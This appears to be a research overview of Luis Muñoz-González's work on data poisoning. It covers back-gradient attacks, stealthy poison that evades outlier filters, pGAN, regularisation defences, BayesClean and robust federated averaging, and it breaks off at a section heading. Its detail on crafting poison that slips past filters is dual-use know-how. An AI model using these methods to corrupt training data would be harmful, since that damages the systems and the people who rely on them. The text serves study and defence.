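# Luis Muñoz-González's research on data poisoning and the integrity of training data

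## Data poisoning and the 2017 attack on neural networks

Luis Muñoz-González is a computer scientist who works on adversarial machine learning, the study of how attackers can manipulate learning systems and how designers can make that harder. According to DeepAI's *Luis Muñoz-González*, a profile from his time at Imperial College London, he received his doctorate from University Carlos III of Madrid in 2014 and then joined Emil Lupu's security group at Imperial. A bibliographic page, also titled *Luis Muñoz-González*, includes Telefónica Research among his affiliations and lists at least 41 papers from 2011 to 2024. He had moved to the Universidad de Alcalá by January 2026, when Javier Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues published *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026). His co-authors include Lupu, Carnerero-Cano and, on the early work, Battista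 Biggio of the University of Cagliari.

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the resulting model performs worse or behaves as the attacker wants. In evasion, by contrast, the attacker disguises an input to a model that has already been trained. Poisoning is possible because many systems learn from data that their owners did not produce and cannot fully check. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of PDFRate, an online service that checks PDF files for malware and lets users confirm or dispute its verdict. A user who keeps giving wrong feedback can gradually degrade a service that learns from it. Malware researchers have a related problem because they gather samples from honeypots, which are machines left open to attack in order to collect malicious software,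 and from shared services such as VirusTotal, where labelling errors are frequent.

Muñoz-González is the first author of the 2017 paper, which he wrote with six colleagues at Imperial and Cagliari. Until then, researchers had devised poisoning attacks only for models that sort inputs into two classes and use mathematically convenient learning methods, such as support vector machines and logistic regression. The new attack was meant to work directly on neural networks.

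The paper describes an attacker by goal and by knowledge. An indiscriminate attack raises the model's errors on inputs in general, while a targeted attack aims at particular inputs or users. When there are more than two classes, the attacker can also choose between generic errors, meaning mistakes of any kind, and specific ones, such as making the model read a handwritten 8 as a 3. In the worst case, the attacker has the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. An attacker who knows less must substitute similar data from elsewhere or a surrogate model, which the attacker trains and attacks in place of the unknown one.

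### The attacker's optimisation problem

A poisoning point is one training example that the attacker controls. Choosing good ones is hard because their effect appears only after the victim has trained on them. Muñoz-González and colleagues write this as a bilevel optimisation problem, that is, an optimisation problem with another one inside it:

$$\max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, \hat{w}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat{w} \in \arg\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}(D_{tr} \cup D_p,\, w)$$

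Here $D_p$ is the set of poisoning points, $D_{tr}$ is the clean training data, and $D_{val}$ is a separate clean set on which the attacker measures the damage. The inner problem, on the right, is ordinary training, in which the victim finds the parameters $\hat{w}$ that minimise the training objective $\mathcal{L}$ on the clean and poisoned data together. In the outer problem, the attacker picks $D_p$ so that those parameters give the largest possible loss $L$ on $D_{val}$. To cause specific errors, the attacker instead relabels $D_{val}$ with the desired mistakes and minimises the loss.

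Carnerero-Cano and colleagues still start from this formulation, and *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (2026) addresses a version in which the attacker maximises the loss on the clean training data itself.

To make the problem manageable, the 2017 attack adjusts one poisoning point at a time and keeps its label fixed. In the experiments, each point usually starts as a copy of a genuine example with a wrong label, and the attack then changes its features step by step to raise the validation loss. The authors concede that attackers do not typically control the labels of training data. Their results therefore apply better to a system like PDFRate, where the user supplies the label, than to one where the victim labels all the data itself.

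Each step needs the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the poisoning point $x$. For a model with a fixed set of parameters, that loss depends on $x$ only through $\hat{w}$, so the attacker has to know how the outcome of training would move if the point moved. Earlier attacks found this by using the fact that training ends where the gradient of the objective is zero. If $x$ shifts a little, $\hat{w}$ must shift too, by just enough to keep that gradient at zero. Solving for the shift gives

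$$\nabla_x L = -\,(\nabla_x \nabla_w \mathcal{L})\,(\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L})^{-1}\, \nabla_w L$$

The middle factor is difficult to compute for large models. For a model with $p$ parameters, $\nabla_w^2 \mathcal{L}$ is a $p$-by-$p$ matrix of second derivatives, and computing and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$ and memory proportional to $p^2$. The convolutional network in the paper, a standard type of image classifier, has more than 450,000 parameters. Its matrix would have about 2×10¹¹ entries and take up about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. The attacker would have to compute a new matrix at every step of optimizing each poisoning point.

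Attackers could already partly avoid this problem by solving the linear system iteratively with the conjugate gradient method, which uses only products of the matrix with vectors, without storing the full matrix. But the formula still assumes that training has reached a point of zero gradient. Practitioners usually stop training a neural network well before that point, and an attacker would have to train the network to high precision repeatedly to reach it.

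### Running training backwards

Back-gradient optimisation does not need that assumption. Justin Domke, and later Dougal Maclaurin and colleagues, had developed it for problems such as tuning a learning algorithm's settings, and Muñoz-González and colleagues applied it to poisoning. It replaces the inner problem with a fixed number $T$ of training steps, each of the form $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\, \nabla_w \mathcal{L}(w_t)$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The parameters after $T$ steps are then an explicit function of the poisoning point, so the attacker can differentiate through the steps from last to first, as backpropagation does through the layers of a network.

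Done naively, this means storing every intermediate set of parameters, which is too much for a large network. The method recomputes them instead. It starts from the final parameters $w_T$ and the gradient of the validation loss there. At each step back it does three things:

- it adds to a running total the effect that the poisoning point had through that training step;
- it carries the sensitivity of the validation loss back through the step;
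- it undoes the parameter update by adding back what gradient descent had subtracted.

After $T$ such steps, the running total is the gradient the attacker wanted. The printed algorithm undoes each update with the gradient at the later position, not the earlier one, so with plain gradient descent it retraces the path only approximately. It uses the matrix only in products with vectors, and its running time is proportional to $T$. Short runs were enough, with 200 steps for a small neural network and between 60 and 100 for linear models.

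### How many points it took

The experiments used three datasets: Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails described by the presence or absence of 54 words; a set of 530 ransomware samples and 549 harmless programs; and MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The linear models were logistic regression and Adaline, an early linear classifier. The poisoning fraction below is the number of poisoning points divided by the total number of training points, including the poisoning points. For Spambase, the count is calculated from the reported fraction.

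| Data and model | Clean training points | Poisoning points | Poisoning fraction | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase, linear models | 100 | about 18 | 15% | rose to as much as 30% |
| Spambase, small neural network | 100 | about 18 | 15% | rose to as much as 25% |
| MNIST, ten digits, logistic regression | 1,000 | 60 | 5.7% | nearly doubled |
| MNIST, making 8s pass for 3s, logistic regression | 1,000 | 40 | 3.8% | on 8s, from about 20% to 50% |
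| MNIST, digits 1, 5 and 6, logistic regression | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | from 2% to 4.3% |
| MNIST, digits 1, 5 and 6, convolutional network | 1,000 | 10 | 1.0% | slight, not significant rise |

Optimising the points clearly made the attack more effective. On the three-digit task, ten digits with random wrong labels raised logistic regression's error only from 2% to 2.1%, while ten optimised ones raised it to 4.3%. The attack on the digit 8 was also fairly precise, since most of the misread 8s were classified as 3s and the error on 3s rose only a little.

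The evidence on neural networks is much thinner than the paper's title suggests. The network attacked on Spambase had a single hidden layer of ten neurons. The attack harmed it somewhat less than the linear models, though on the ransomware data the network seemed equally vulnerable. The convolutional network was the only deep one, and the attack hardly affected it. The authors present that experiment as a proof of concept, the first poisoning of a deep network that takes all its layers into account, and say their main limitation is the lack of a thorough test on deep networks. The experiment used only ten poisoning points in a thousand on an easy three-digit classification task, so it could not show whether deep networks resist poisoning or this attack was too weak.

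All these figures also come from very small training sets, and all assume an attacker who knows everything about the victim.

### Transfer between models

An attacker who does not know the victim's algorithm depends on transferability, the extent to which poisoned data designed to harm one model also harms another. Muñoz-González and colleagues were the first to test this systematically for poisoning. They let the attacker see the exact training set and hid only the learning algorithm, so their results are closer to an upper limit than to what an outsider could expect to achieve.

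On the spam and ransomware data, poisoning points made for one linear model harmed the other about as much. These points harmed the small neural network less, but its performance still dropped noticeably. Points made for the small network had much less effect on the linear models. Points made for logistic regression had no effect on the convolutional network, and points made for the convolutional network harmed logistic regression no more than random wrong labels would.

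The images may explain that last result. The digits crafted against the convolutional network looked identical to the originals. Changes that small are irrelevant to a linear model, so only the wrong label remains of the attack. The digits crafted against logistic regression had visibly changed.

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out a more general account, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2019. Three of the 2017 authors, though not Muñoz-González, took part. They approximate the victim's loss by a straight line around the starting point and ask how much a change crafted on the surrogate will raise it. Three quantities come out of this:

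- The size of the victim's gradient sets a ceiling on the damage. Within one type of model, stronger regularisation, a penalty in training that keeps the model simple, shrinks this gradient and makes the model harder to poison.
- The alignment of the two models' gradients, measured as the cosine of the angle between them, gives the share of that ceiling which a transferred attack achieves. A cosine of 1 means that nothing is lost by attacking the surrogate.
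- The variability of the surrogate's loss, when it is trained on different samples of similar data, indicates whether the attacker has found a real weakness or a quirk of one sample.

Simple, strongly regularised surrogates worked best for evasion, while alignment mattered most for poisoning, where the best surrogates were generally those whose complexity matched the victim's. Demontis and colleagues tested poisoning on classifiers that distinguished 8s from 9s, using 500 clean training digits and up to 125 poisoning points (20% of the combined set), and also on photographs of faces. In some cases, poisoning points made on a surrogate did more harm than those made on the victim, because a smoother surrogate let the optimisation find a better solution.

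Poison made on simple linear models again had little effect on neural networks. Demontis and colleagues suggest that a model with large capacity can fit a few odd examples without changing how it treats the rest, whereas a linear model has to move its entire boundary. This is consistent with the failed transfer from logistic regression to the convolutional network, but they did not test the explanation separately. They also did not craft any poison on a neural network, so their experiments cannot explain the weak transfer in the other direction. Two years after the back-gradient paper, they still called efficient indiscriminate attacks on neural networks an open problem.

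How well poison transfers between models remains an open question. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) lists poison that works across architectures as a direction for future research. In *Pick Your Poison* (2026), sets of poison chosen using one language model transferred unevenly to nine others.

### Deep networks after 2017

Muñoz-González and his co-authors had left a larger test for later, and Lu, Kamath and Yu of the University of Waterloo ran one in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). They used the back-gradient attack on the full MNIST data, adding about 1,260 poisoning points to 42,000 clean ones, or 2.9% of the total. Accuracy fell by 2.53 percentage points for logistic regression, 0.37 for a small fully connected network and 0.09 for a convolutional one. Crafting the poison for the convolutional network took 2,153 hours, about three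 months, because the attack builds its points one by one. Reversing the training steps had removed the need for the giant matrix, but the method was still far too slow for a dataset of ordinary size.

Some of the drop in effect comes from the size of the training set. Lu and colleagues kept poison at 3% of the clean data and varied the amount of clean data. The back-gradient attack became less effective as the set grew, and so did an older attack on support vector machines. A percentage measured on 100 emails or 1,000 digits is therefore weak evidence about a dataset many times larger, and probably overstates the danger there.

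Their own attack does better. It treats poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the victim responds by training. It returns to the formula with the matrix of second derivatives, which it handles with the conjugate gradient method. The bigger change is that a separate neural network generates all the poisoning points together, so the amount of computation no longer rises with their number. The points also keep their correct labels. At the same 2.9%, the convolutional network lost 1.11 points of accuracy after 75 hours of computation, which more than doubled its error from 0.87% to 1.98%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the accuracy of ResNet-18, a widely used deep network, fell from 94.95% to 89.41%.

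Were the networks robust, or were the attacks still poor? Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, took this up by supposing that the attacker wants the victim to end training at particular parameters $w$. Training can stop there only if the gradients of the poisoned and the clean data cancel:

$$g_{clean}(w) + \varepsilon\, g_{poison}(w) = 0$$

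where $\varepsilon$ is the number of poisoning points divided by the number of clean ones. In logistic regression a single point can pull only so hard. Measured along $w$, its gradient never goes below about −0.28, whatever its features are. If the clean data resist $w$ strongly, a few points cannot outweigh them, and there is a threshold,

$$\tau = \frac{\langle w,\, g_{clean}(w)\rangle}{0.28}$$

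below which no algorithm, however clever, can bring the victim to $w$. Ordinary least-squares regression has no such limit. If the attacker may choose extreme enough values, any positive amount of poison will do. For neural networks a similar condition is necessary, but meeting it does not guarantee success.

Poisoning can reduce accuracy even below the threshold. Lu and colleagues obtained harmful parameters by tampering directly with a trained model, then searched for poisoning points whose gradients would cancel those of the clean data at those parameters. The threshold was 0.98 for the convolutional network on MNIST, or nearly one poisoning point for every clean one, and 1.29 for ResNet-18. At $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the attack moved the models only part of the way to the target parameters, but it still cut accuracy by 9.55 points on the convolutional network and 13.73 on ResNet-18.

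Much of the apparent robustness of neural networks was therefore due to weak attacks. Some of it is real, since on MNIST the same method lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 22.97 points and the convolutional network's by 9.55. The strongest results also depend on poisoned images with pixel values outside the range of genuine ones. Clipping the values to that range reduced the convolutional network's drop in accuracy to 5.87 points. In his doctoral thesis, *Trustworthy Machine Learning with Data in the Wild* (2025), Lu argues that neural networks are significantly more robust to this kind of attack than linear models. He makes an exception for networks that reuse features learned on another task, which become more vulnerable when the new task is very different from the original one, as when a developer adapts a general model to medical data.

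Other papers report much larger effects. *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack* (2026) reports that a ResNet-18 reached only about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, no better than guessing, and 1.98% on a dataset with 100 classes. These attacks change the training images themselves, and often all of them, as Lu and colleagues point out. This suits someone who wants to stop others from training models on their pictures. An attacker who can only add examples to someone else's dataset does not control the rest of it, so the two kinds of results are not directly comparable.

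Muñoz-González's recent work has moved to regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a class. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe theirs as the first study of optimal indiscriminate attacks on deep regression networks. They still estimate the gradient from a shortened training run, as in 2017, but the attacker's objective now also penalizes points that a filter would be likely to catch.

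## Filtering poisoned data, and attacks that evade the filters, 2018 to 2026

The penalty on detectable points in the 2026 attack addresses a weakness that Muñoz-González and his Imperial colleagues had found in earlier attacks, including their own. Those attacks, which the literature calls "optimal", chose poisoning points only for the damage they would do, provided each feature stayed within its permitted range. With a linear classifier, the attacker can increase a point's influence by moving it further out, so optimised points tend to end up at the edge of the range, far from genuine examples with the same label. In *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018) used that distance to remove the poisoning points.

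### Outlier filters and label flipping

The filter depends on a small set of trusted examples. For each class, the defender gives every trusted example an outlier score, such as the distance to its fifth-nearest neighbour, and sets a threshold at a high percentile of those scores. With a threshold at the 99th percentile, the filter should discard about 1% of genuine data. The filter then removes any new training point that scores above the threshold for its labelled class. Unlike an earlier defence for logistic regression, it does not require the defender to guess how much of the data is poisoned.

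Paudice and colleagues tested linear classifiers on the Spambase emails and on MNIST 1s and 7s. They added one poisoning point for every five clean ones, or 40 for 200 emails and 160 for 800 digits. They call this 20% because they divide by the number of clean points, but it is 16.7% of all the training data. The table gives test errors with the threshold at the 99th percentile.

| Filter | Spambase, clean | Spambase, poisoned | MNIST, clean | MNIST, poisoned |
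|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Distance to fifth-nearest trusted example | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| The same, among 20 random trusted examples | 11.3% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| Distance to nearest of 20 random trusted examples | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 11.4% | 13.7% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Local density | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

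Most of the filters undid almost all the damage on the emails. They also prevented most of it on the digits, but the error there was still nearly twice its clean level. The density filter was fragile on the digits, where a stricter threshold, at the 90th percentile, gave an error of 15.5% on the poisoned data. The authors attributed this to the difficulty of estimating density in high dimensions, since each image has 784 pixels.

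Label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels examples without changing their content, was harder to filter. On Spambase, random flips at the same level of poisoning raised the error to 18.0%, slightly less than the optimised points did. With the filter on, the flips still produced an error of 14.9%, against 11.6% for the optimised points. The cruder attack did more harm after filtering because a real email with the wrong label lies closer to its new class than an artificial point at the edge of the range does. On MNIST, the filter worked well against flips that the attacker had chosen for their harm, so the problem depends on the data. These results show that an attack's effect on an unprotected model doesn't reliably predict its effect on a system that filters its training data.

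A second defence from 2018 corrects labels instead of deleting points. Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu describe it in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*. The defender looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours of each training point. If the share of neighbours with the most common label reaches a threshold $\eta$ of at least one half, the point takes that label. This will also change the labels of some genuine points near the border between classes, but Paudice and his colleagues expect these mistakes to fall about equally on both sides and to do little harm.

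To test this, they wrote a stronger label-flipping attack, which repeatedly makes the single flip that most increases the error on a validation set. With 100 training examples, 20 flips multiplied a linear classifier's error by 2.8 on breast-cancer data, 6.0 on MNIST 1s and 7s, and 4.5 on Spambase. Relabelling brought the error close to its clean level on the breast-cancer data and Spambase, and left it slightly higher on MNIST. It did little harm when the data was unpoisoned. The defender again needed some trusted data, this time to choose $k$.

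Relabelling works only if genuine points surround the poisoned ones. An attacker can evade it by placing several poisoning points with the same wrong label close together, so that each one's nearest neighbours share its label. Paudice and colleagues left such colluding points for future work, along with attackers who deliberately avoid detection.

### pGAN: poison that resembles genuine data

Muñoz-González, Pfitzner and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets*, built an attack of that kind. A generative adversarial net is a pair of neural networks trained against each other: a generator produces artificial examples, and a discriminator tries to tell them from real ones. Their system, pGAN, adds a third component, a classifier that stands in for the victim and trains on a mixture of genuine and generated data. The generator has to fool the discriminator and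 harm the classifier at once:

$$\min_{G}\;\max_{D,\,C}\;\; \alpha\, V(D,G) + (1-\alpha)\, W(C,G)$$

$V$ is the usual objective of a generative adversarial net, which is high when the discriminator $D$ separates real from generated examples. $W$ is the classifier's training loss with its sign reversed, so the generator $G$ lowers it by producing points on which the classifier $C$ performs badly. At $\alpha = 1$ the generator is trained only to imitate the real data, and at $\alpha = 0$ it is trained only to raise the classifier's loss, whether or not its points resemble real data.

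Unlike the back-gradient attack, pGAN does not have to differentiate through a whole training run. Its generator responds to the classifier's current state and, once trained, can produce any number of points. This makes the attack practical on larger datasets, but it no longer directly optimizes for the victim's final error. Muñoz-González and his co-authors describe pGAN as a suboptimal approximation of the older attacks.

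They tested it with the 2018 filter on, using the version that measures distance to the fifth-nearest of 20 random trusted examples, and set the threshold to keep 95% of genuine data. One task was to separate 3s from 5s in MNIST, and the other was to separate sneakers from ankle boots in Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures. The poisoned examples were labeled 5 in the first task and ankle boot in the second.

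At $\alpha = 0.1$, the most damaging of the five settings compared, the MNIST error rose from 2.5% to more than 12% when 40% of the training data was poison. The error on Fashion-MNIST started higher, at 4.75%, but the attack had less effect on it. On MNIST, the filter removed a smaller share of the poison than of the genuine data whenever $\alpha$ was 0.1 or more. The generator avoided unusual examples, so its output looked more typical than real handwriting.

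The filter therefore could not tell poisoned data from genuine data, though the test favoured the attacker. Threes and fives look alike, and the filter did not catch many of the poisoned points even when they were undisguised. The damage was also modest for the amount of poison. The generated images replaced genuine ones of the same label, so at 40% poison they made up 400 of the 500 training images labelled 5. With 20% poison, the gap between the poisoned and the clean classifier narrowed as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

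An attack with a narrower goal needed less poison. In a test on all ten digits with 10,000 training examples, 4% poison raised the rate at which the classifier labelled 3s as 5s from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error rose only slightly. However, 4% is 400 images, or about 40% of the number expected for a single digit.

Muñoz-González and colleagues also compared pGAN with a stealthy form of label flipping, in which the attacker relabels only examples that already resemble the other class. pGAN did more harm and, as the attacker intended, raised only one of the two kinds of error, whereas label flipping raised both.

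### Regularisation and trusted data

A defender can also use regularisation, so that a few odd points move the model less. In the common L2 form, which penalises large parameters, the model minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(w) + \frac{e^{\lambda}}{2}\,\lVert w \rVert_2^2$$

where a higher $\lambda$ means a stronger penalty and a stiffer model. Xiao and colleagues had reported in 2015 that regularised linear classifiers were still very vulnerable to poisoning, but they had kept $\lambda$ constant however much poison they added. The 2018 filtering experiments on MNIST made the same simplification, and their authors left its effect for later study.

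*Regularisation Can Mitigate Poisoning Attacks*, in its 2020 version, first set out the objection to a fixed $\lambda$. Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, gave it a full treatment, which the journal *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* published in 2024. A defender with some trusted data would notice that poison was making the model worse on those data, and would raise $\lambda$ to compensate. An attack computed against a constant value, chosen when the data were clean, therefore overstates what the attacker can do to such a defender. The new formulation adds the defender's choice of $\lambda$ to the bilevel problem of 2017, so that both sides can move:

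$$\min_{\lambda}\;\max_{D_p}\; L\big(D_{val},\, \hat{w}(\lambda, D_p)\big)$$

The defender picks $\lambda$ to minimise the loss on the trusted set $D_{val}$, and the attacker, who knows that set, picks the poison to maximise that loss. Ordinary cross-validation, which tunes a model on parts of its own training data, would work less well for the defender because every part would contain poison.

The experiments used pairs of classes from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, with 5,000 training images, 500 or 1,000 trusted ones and up to 35% poison. The models were logistic regression and networks with two hidden layers. Poisoning sharply increased the error of models without regularisation, and of logistic regression with a $\lambda$ tuned once on clean data. A very high fixed $\lambda$ limited the increase but made the model less accurate without poison. Tuning $\lambda$ on trusted data avoided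 most of that trade-off. With no poison, the model was about as accurate as an unregularised one, and under heavy poisoning, logistic regression was about as accurate as it was with the very high $\lambda$. The benefit was larger for the neural networks, which give an attacker more freedom to change the boundary between classes.

The chosen $\lambda$ rose with the amount of poison and then levelled off, so this protection is limited. A larger trusted set did not always help, because in this worst case the attacker also sees it and can use it to design better poison. In a shorter workshop paper, *Regularization Can Help Mitigate Poisoning Attacks... with the Right Hyperparameters*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2021) concluded that organisations training on untrusted data should retune regularly.

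None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection, and Carnerero-Cano and colleagues left combining regularisation with filtering for future work. They mention results from Koh, Steinhardt and Liang suggesting that stronger regularisation can sometimes make outlier detectors less effective. The combined benefit may therefore be smaller than the sum of the two defences' separate benefits.

### Stealthy attacks on regression

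In regression, an attacker can shift a label slightly instead of replacing one class with another. The 2026 paper by Carnerero-Cano and colleagues uses this freedom. The attacker knows the training data and the model but not the defence, and chooses poisoning points to maximise

$$\alpha\, L(D_{val}, \hat{w}) - (1-\alpha)\, R(D_p)$$

The first term is the model's error on clean validation data, and $R$ is the risk of detection. A higher $\alpha$ gives more weight to damage and less to disguise. In pGAN it does the opposite, so the two papers' $\alpha$ values are not comparable.

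$R$ is the product of the poison's losses under two copies of the model trained on clean data, one shifted up and one shifted down by $\sigma$, the typical size of the clean model's errors. It falls to zero when every point in a batch lies exactly on one of the shifted lines. Disguising the poison therefore moves it to about one standard deviation from the true line. Ordinary noise puts many genuine points at that distance, but the poison is still off to one side, where it can pull the fit. Without adjustment, one term can be so much larger than the other that points jump from outliers to inliers as $\alpha$ changes, so each term is divided by a reference value.

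They tested the attack on four datasets: interest rates on peer-to-peer loans, heart disease, Boston house prices and the energy use of household appliances. The training sets ranged from 253 to 9,868 points, and the poisoning fraction from 0 to 45%. Three established defences came first:

- TRIM repeatedly fits the model, keeps the points with the smallest errors and fits again to those.
- Huber regression keeps all the points but limits the influence of large errors.
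- SEVER removes points whose gradients stand out from the rest along the main direction of variation.

Each defence's score is the reduction in test error compared with an unprotected model, so a negative score means that the defence increased the error. At $\alpha = 0.1$, the stealthiest setting, most scores were negative. Some defences increased the error even at $\alpha = 1$, where the poison is conspicuous, once it exceeded about 15% of the data. Huber regression did poorly on every dataset except the appliances dataset.

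Some of this comes from how the authors configured the defences. The attacks used up to 45% poison, so the authors set the defences that need a rejection rate to discard 40% of the points at every level of poisoning. When only 10% of the data is poisoned, such a defence discards genuine points amounting to at least 30% of the data. The stealthiest poison also does the least damage to an unprotected model, so a defence has little to gain by removing it. The negative scores show that a filter can do more harm than good when the defender does not know how much poison there is, as is normal in practice, but not that a well-calibrated TRIM would have done as badly.

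The experiments also used no regularisation. The authors set $\lambda$ to zero after cross-validation on clean data had selected a very low value, the kind of tuning they had warned about in earlier work. Whether a $\lambda$ tuned on trusted data would weaken a stealthy attack is therefore still untested.

### When genuine points have the larger errors

TRIM also failed in a simpler setting, a synthetic example with one input variable, even though Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave it the exact number of poisoned points. It worked with 20% poison, but from about 24% it began to keep poisoned points and reject genuine ones. The researchers explain that TRIM selects points by their error under a model that the poison has already shifted. With enough poison, the model fits the poisoned points better than the genuine ones, so TRIM rejects the genuine ones.

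Carnerero Cano (2024) had quantified this idea as "poisonability" in *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, a doctoral thesis that Lupu and Muñoz-González supervised. Poisonability concerns the number of poisoning points at which clean and poisoned points have the same average error under the poisoned model. The thesis determines it for linear regression.

An even simpler model shows the pattern. Suppose the model predicts a single constant, the genuine values scatter around zero with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $f$ of the data is poison, all of it at distance $d$. Least squares then predicts $fd$. The mean squared error is $\sigma^2 + f^2d^2$ on the genuine points and $(1-f)^2d^2$ on the poison, and the two are equal when

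$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}\right)$$

Conspicuous poison at $d = 3\sigma$ has a larger average error than the genuine data until it makes up 44% of the data. This threshold falls to 28% at $d = 1.5\sigma$ and to zero at $d = \sigma$, where the poison never has the larger average error. The disguise term in the 2026 attack moves the poisoned points to roughly this distance.

### BayesClean

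The defence that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose, BayesClean, still looks at how far each point lies from a prediction, but it lets the tolerance grow with the model's uncertainty. It fits a Bayesian linear regression, which gives each prediction a mean and a variance:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \hat{\beta}^{-1} + x_*^{\top}\,\Sigma\, x_*$$

The first part is the estimated noise in the data, and the second is the uncertainty about the model's parameters, whose covariance is $\Sigma$. More data normally shrinks the second part. But when poisoned and genuine points follow different patterns, no single line fits both well, which raises the estimated noise and therefore the total variance. BayesClean rejects points that are more than a set number of standard deviations from the predicted mean. Because the standard deviation grows under attack, BayesClean is less likely to reject genuine points just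 because the line has moved.

BayesClean needs neither a trusted dataset nor an estimate of the poisoning fraction. It does need two constants to set the width of the band, but these were kept the same for all datasets and amounts of poison. In the synthetic example, it still removed the poison at 30%, where TRIM had failed. On the four real datasets, it was about as good as the other defences against small amounts of conspicuous poison, and better than most above 20 to 30%, including against stealthy attacks. DUTI, a method that finds harmful points using a small trusted set, also did well except on the Boston house prices.

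Deep networks were harder to protect. Poisoning the loan and heart-disease data raised the error of small networks with two hidden layers more than it had for linear regression. BayesClean was competitive with the other defences in most of these tests, particularly against large amounts of stealthy poison. But the scores were often negative, meaning that the network would have done better with no filter. BayesClean also uses a linear model to assess the data, whatever model the defender then trains.

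All the poison used to test BayesClean was designed against an unprotected model, so the filter has not been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. Such an attacker could try to exploit the widening band, since a filter that tolerates more genuine variation under attack also leaves more room for poison.

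## Malicious participants in federated learning, 2019 to 2026

BayesClean and the filters before it all examine individual training examples. In federated learning, participants such as phones or hospitals keep their data, train on it locally and send model updates to a server, which combines them. The server cannot check the data for wrong labels or odd inputs, so a defence can examine only the updates.

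The standard way to combine them is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues described in 2017. In each round, the server sends the current model to some or all of the participants. Each one runs several steps of gradient descent on its own data and returns its new parameters $w^k_{t+1}$. The server then computes

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

where $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant $k$ holds and $n$ is the total for that round.

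One bad participant can ruin the shared model because averaging doesn't limit how much a single value can change the result. If ten participants hold equal amounts of data and one adds a vector $v$ to its honest parameters, the shared model moves by $v/10$. The attacker can therefore move the model by any amount by adding ten times that amount to its parameters. A broken device that returns random numbers can do similar damage. Researchers call both kinds of participant Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for components that may behave in any way.

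Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule meant to withstand malicious participants. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. Krum picks the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and Multi-Krum repeats that choice several times and averages the updates it picked. None of these rules accounts for how much data each participant holds.

### Adaptive Federated Averaging

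Muñoz-González, Co and Lupu (2019), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning through Adaptive Model Averaging*, kept the weighted average but let the server decide in each round whose updates enter it. Muñoz-González is the first author. Their method, Adaptive Federated Averaging (AFA), also remembers how often each participant has failed the test:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k \in G} \frac{p_k\, n_k}{N}\, w^k_{t+1}, \qquad N = \sum_{k \in G} p_k\, n_k$$

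$G$ is the set of participants whose updates the server accepts in this round, and $p_k$ is the estimated probability that participant $k$ sends good updates. The server finds $G$ as follows:

1. It computes the weighted average of everyone's parameters.
2. It measures the cosine similarity $s_k$ between that average and each participant's parameters.
3. It takes the mean, the median and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of these similarities. If the mean is below the median, it rejects every participant with $s_k < \text{median} - \xi\sigma$. Otherwise it rejects those with $s_k > \text{median} + \xi\sigma$.
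4. If it has rejected anyone, it recomputes the average without them, raises $\xi$ and starts again. It stops when a pass rejects nobody.

In the experiments, $\xi$ started at 2 and rose by 0.5 with each pass, so that later passes would reject fewer honest participants.

An update can be rejected for being too similar to the average because colluding participants, or a single device that sends enormous values, drag the average towards themselves. Their similarity is then close to 1, while the honest updates score lower. As long as most participants are honest, the median similarity should be an honest value, and whether the mean is above or below it shows which side the outliers are on.

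This works if all honest participants have the same similarity and a minority of bad participants share another value. If the bad participants are a fraction $f$ of the total and their value is at distance $d$ from the honest one, the standard deviation is $d\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. This is less than $d/2$, so the bad group lies more than two standard deviations from the median and the first pass removes it. Variation among honest participants helps the attacker, because it increases the standard deviation and lets the bad group pull the median towards itself. If the honest similarities follow a normal distribution, a bad group of 20% escapes unless it lies at least about four honest standard deviations from the honest mean, and for a group of 30% the distance is about nine.

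The reliability score $p_k$ is the mean of a Beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a probability. Every participant starts at Beta(3, 3), centred on one half. Each accepted update adds one to the first parameter, and each rejected update adds one to the second. The server blocks a participant for the rest of training once there is a more than 95% probability that its reliability is at most one half.

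After five bad updates and no good ones, the distribution is Beta(3, 8). The participant's expected reliability is 3/11, or 0.27, and the probability that its reliability is at most one half is 0.945. A sixth bad update raises that probability to 0.967. By this calculation the server should block a participant after six bad updates, but Muñoz-González and colleagues report a minimum of five. If a participant's updates alternately passed and failed, its expected reliability would stay near one half and the server would never block it.

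### Tests against other rules

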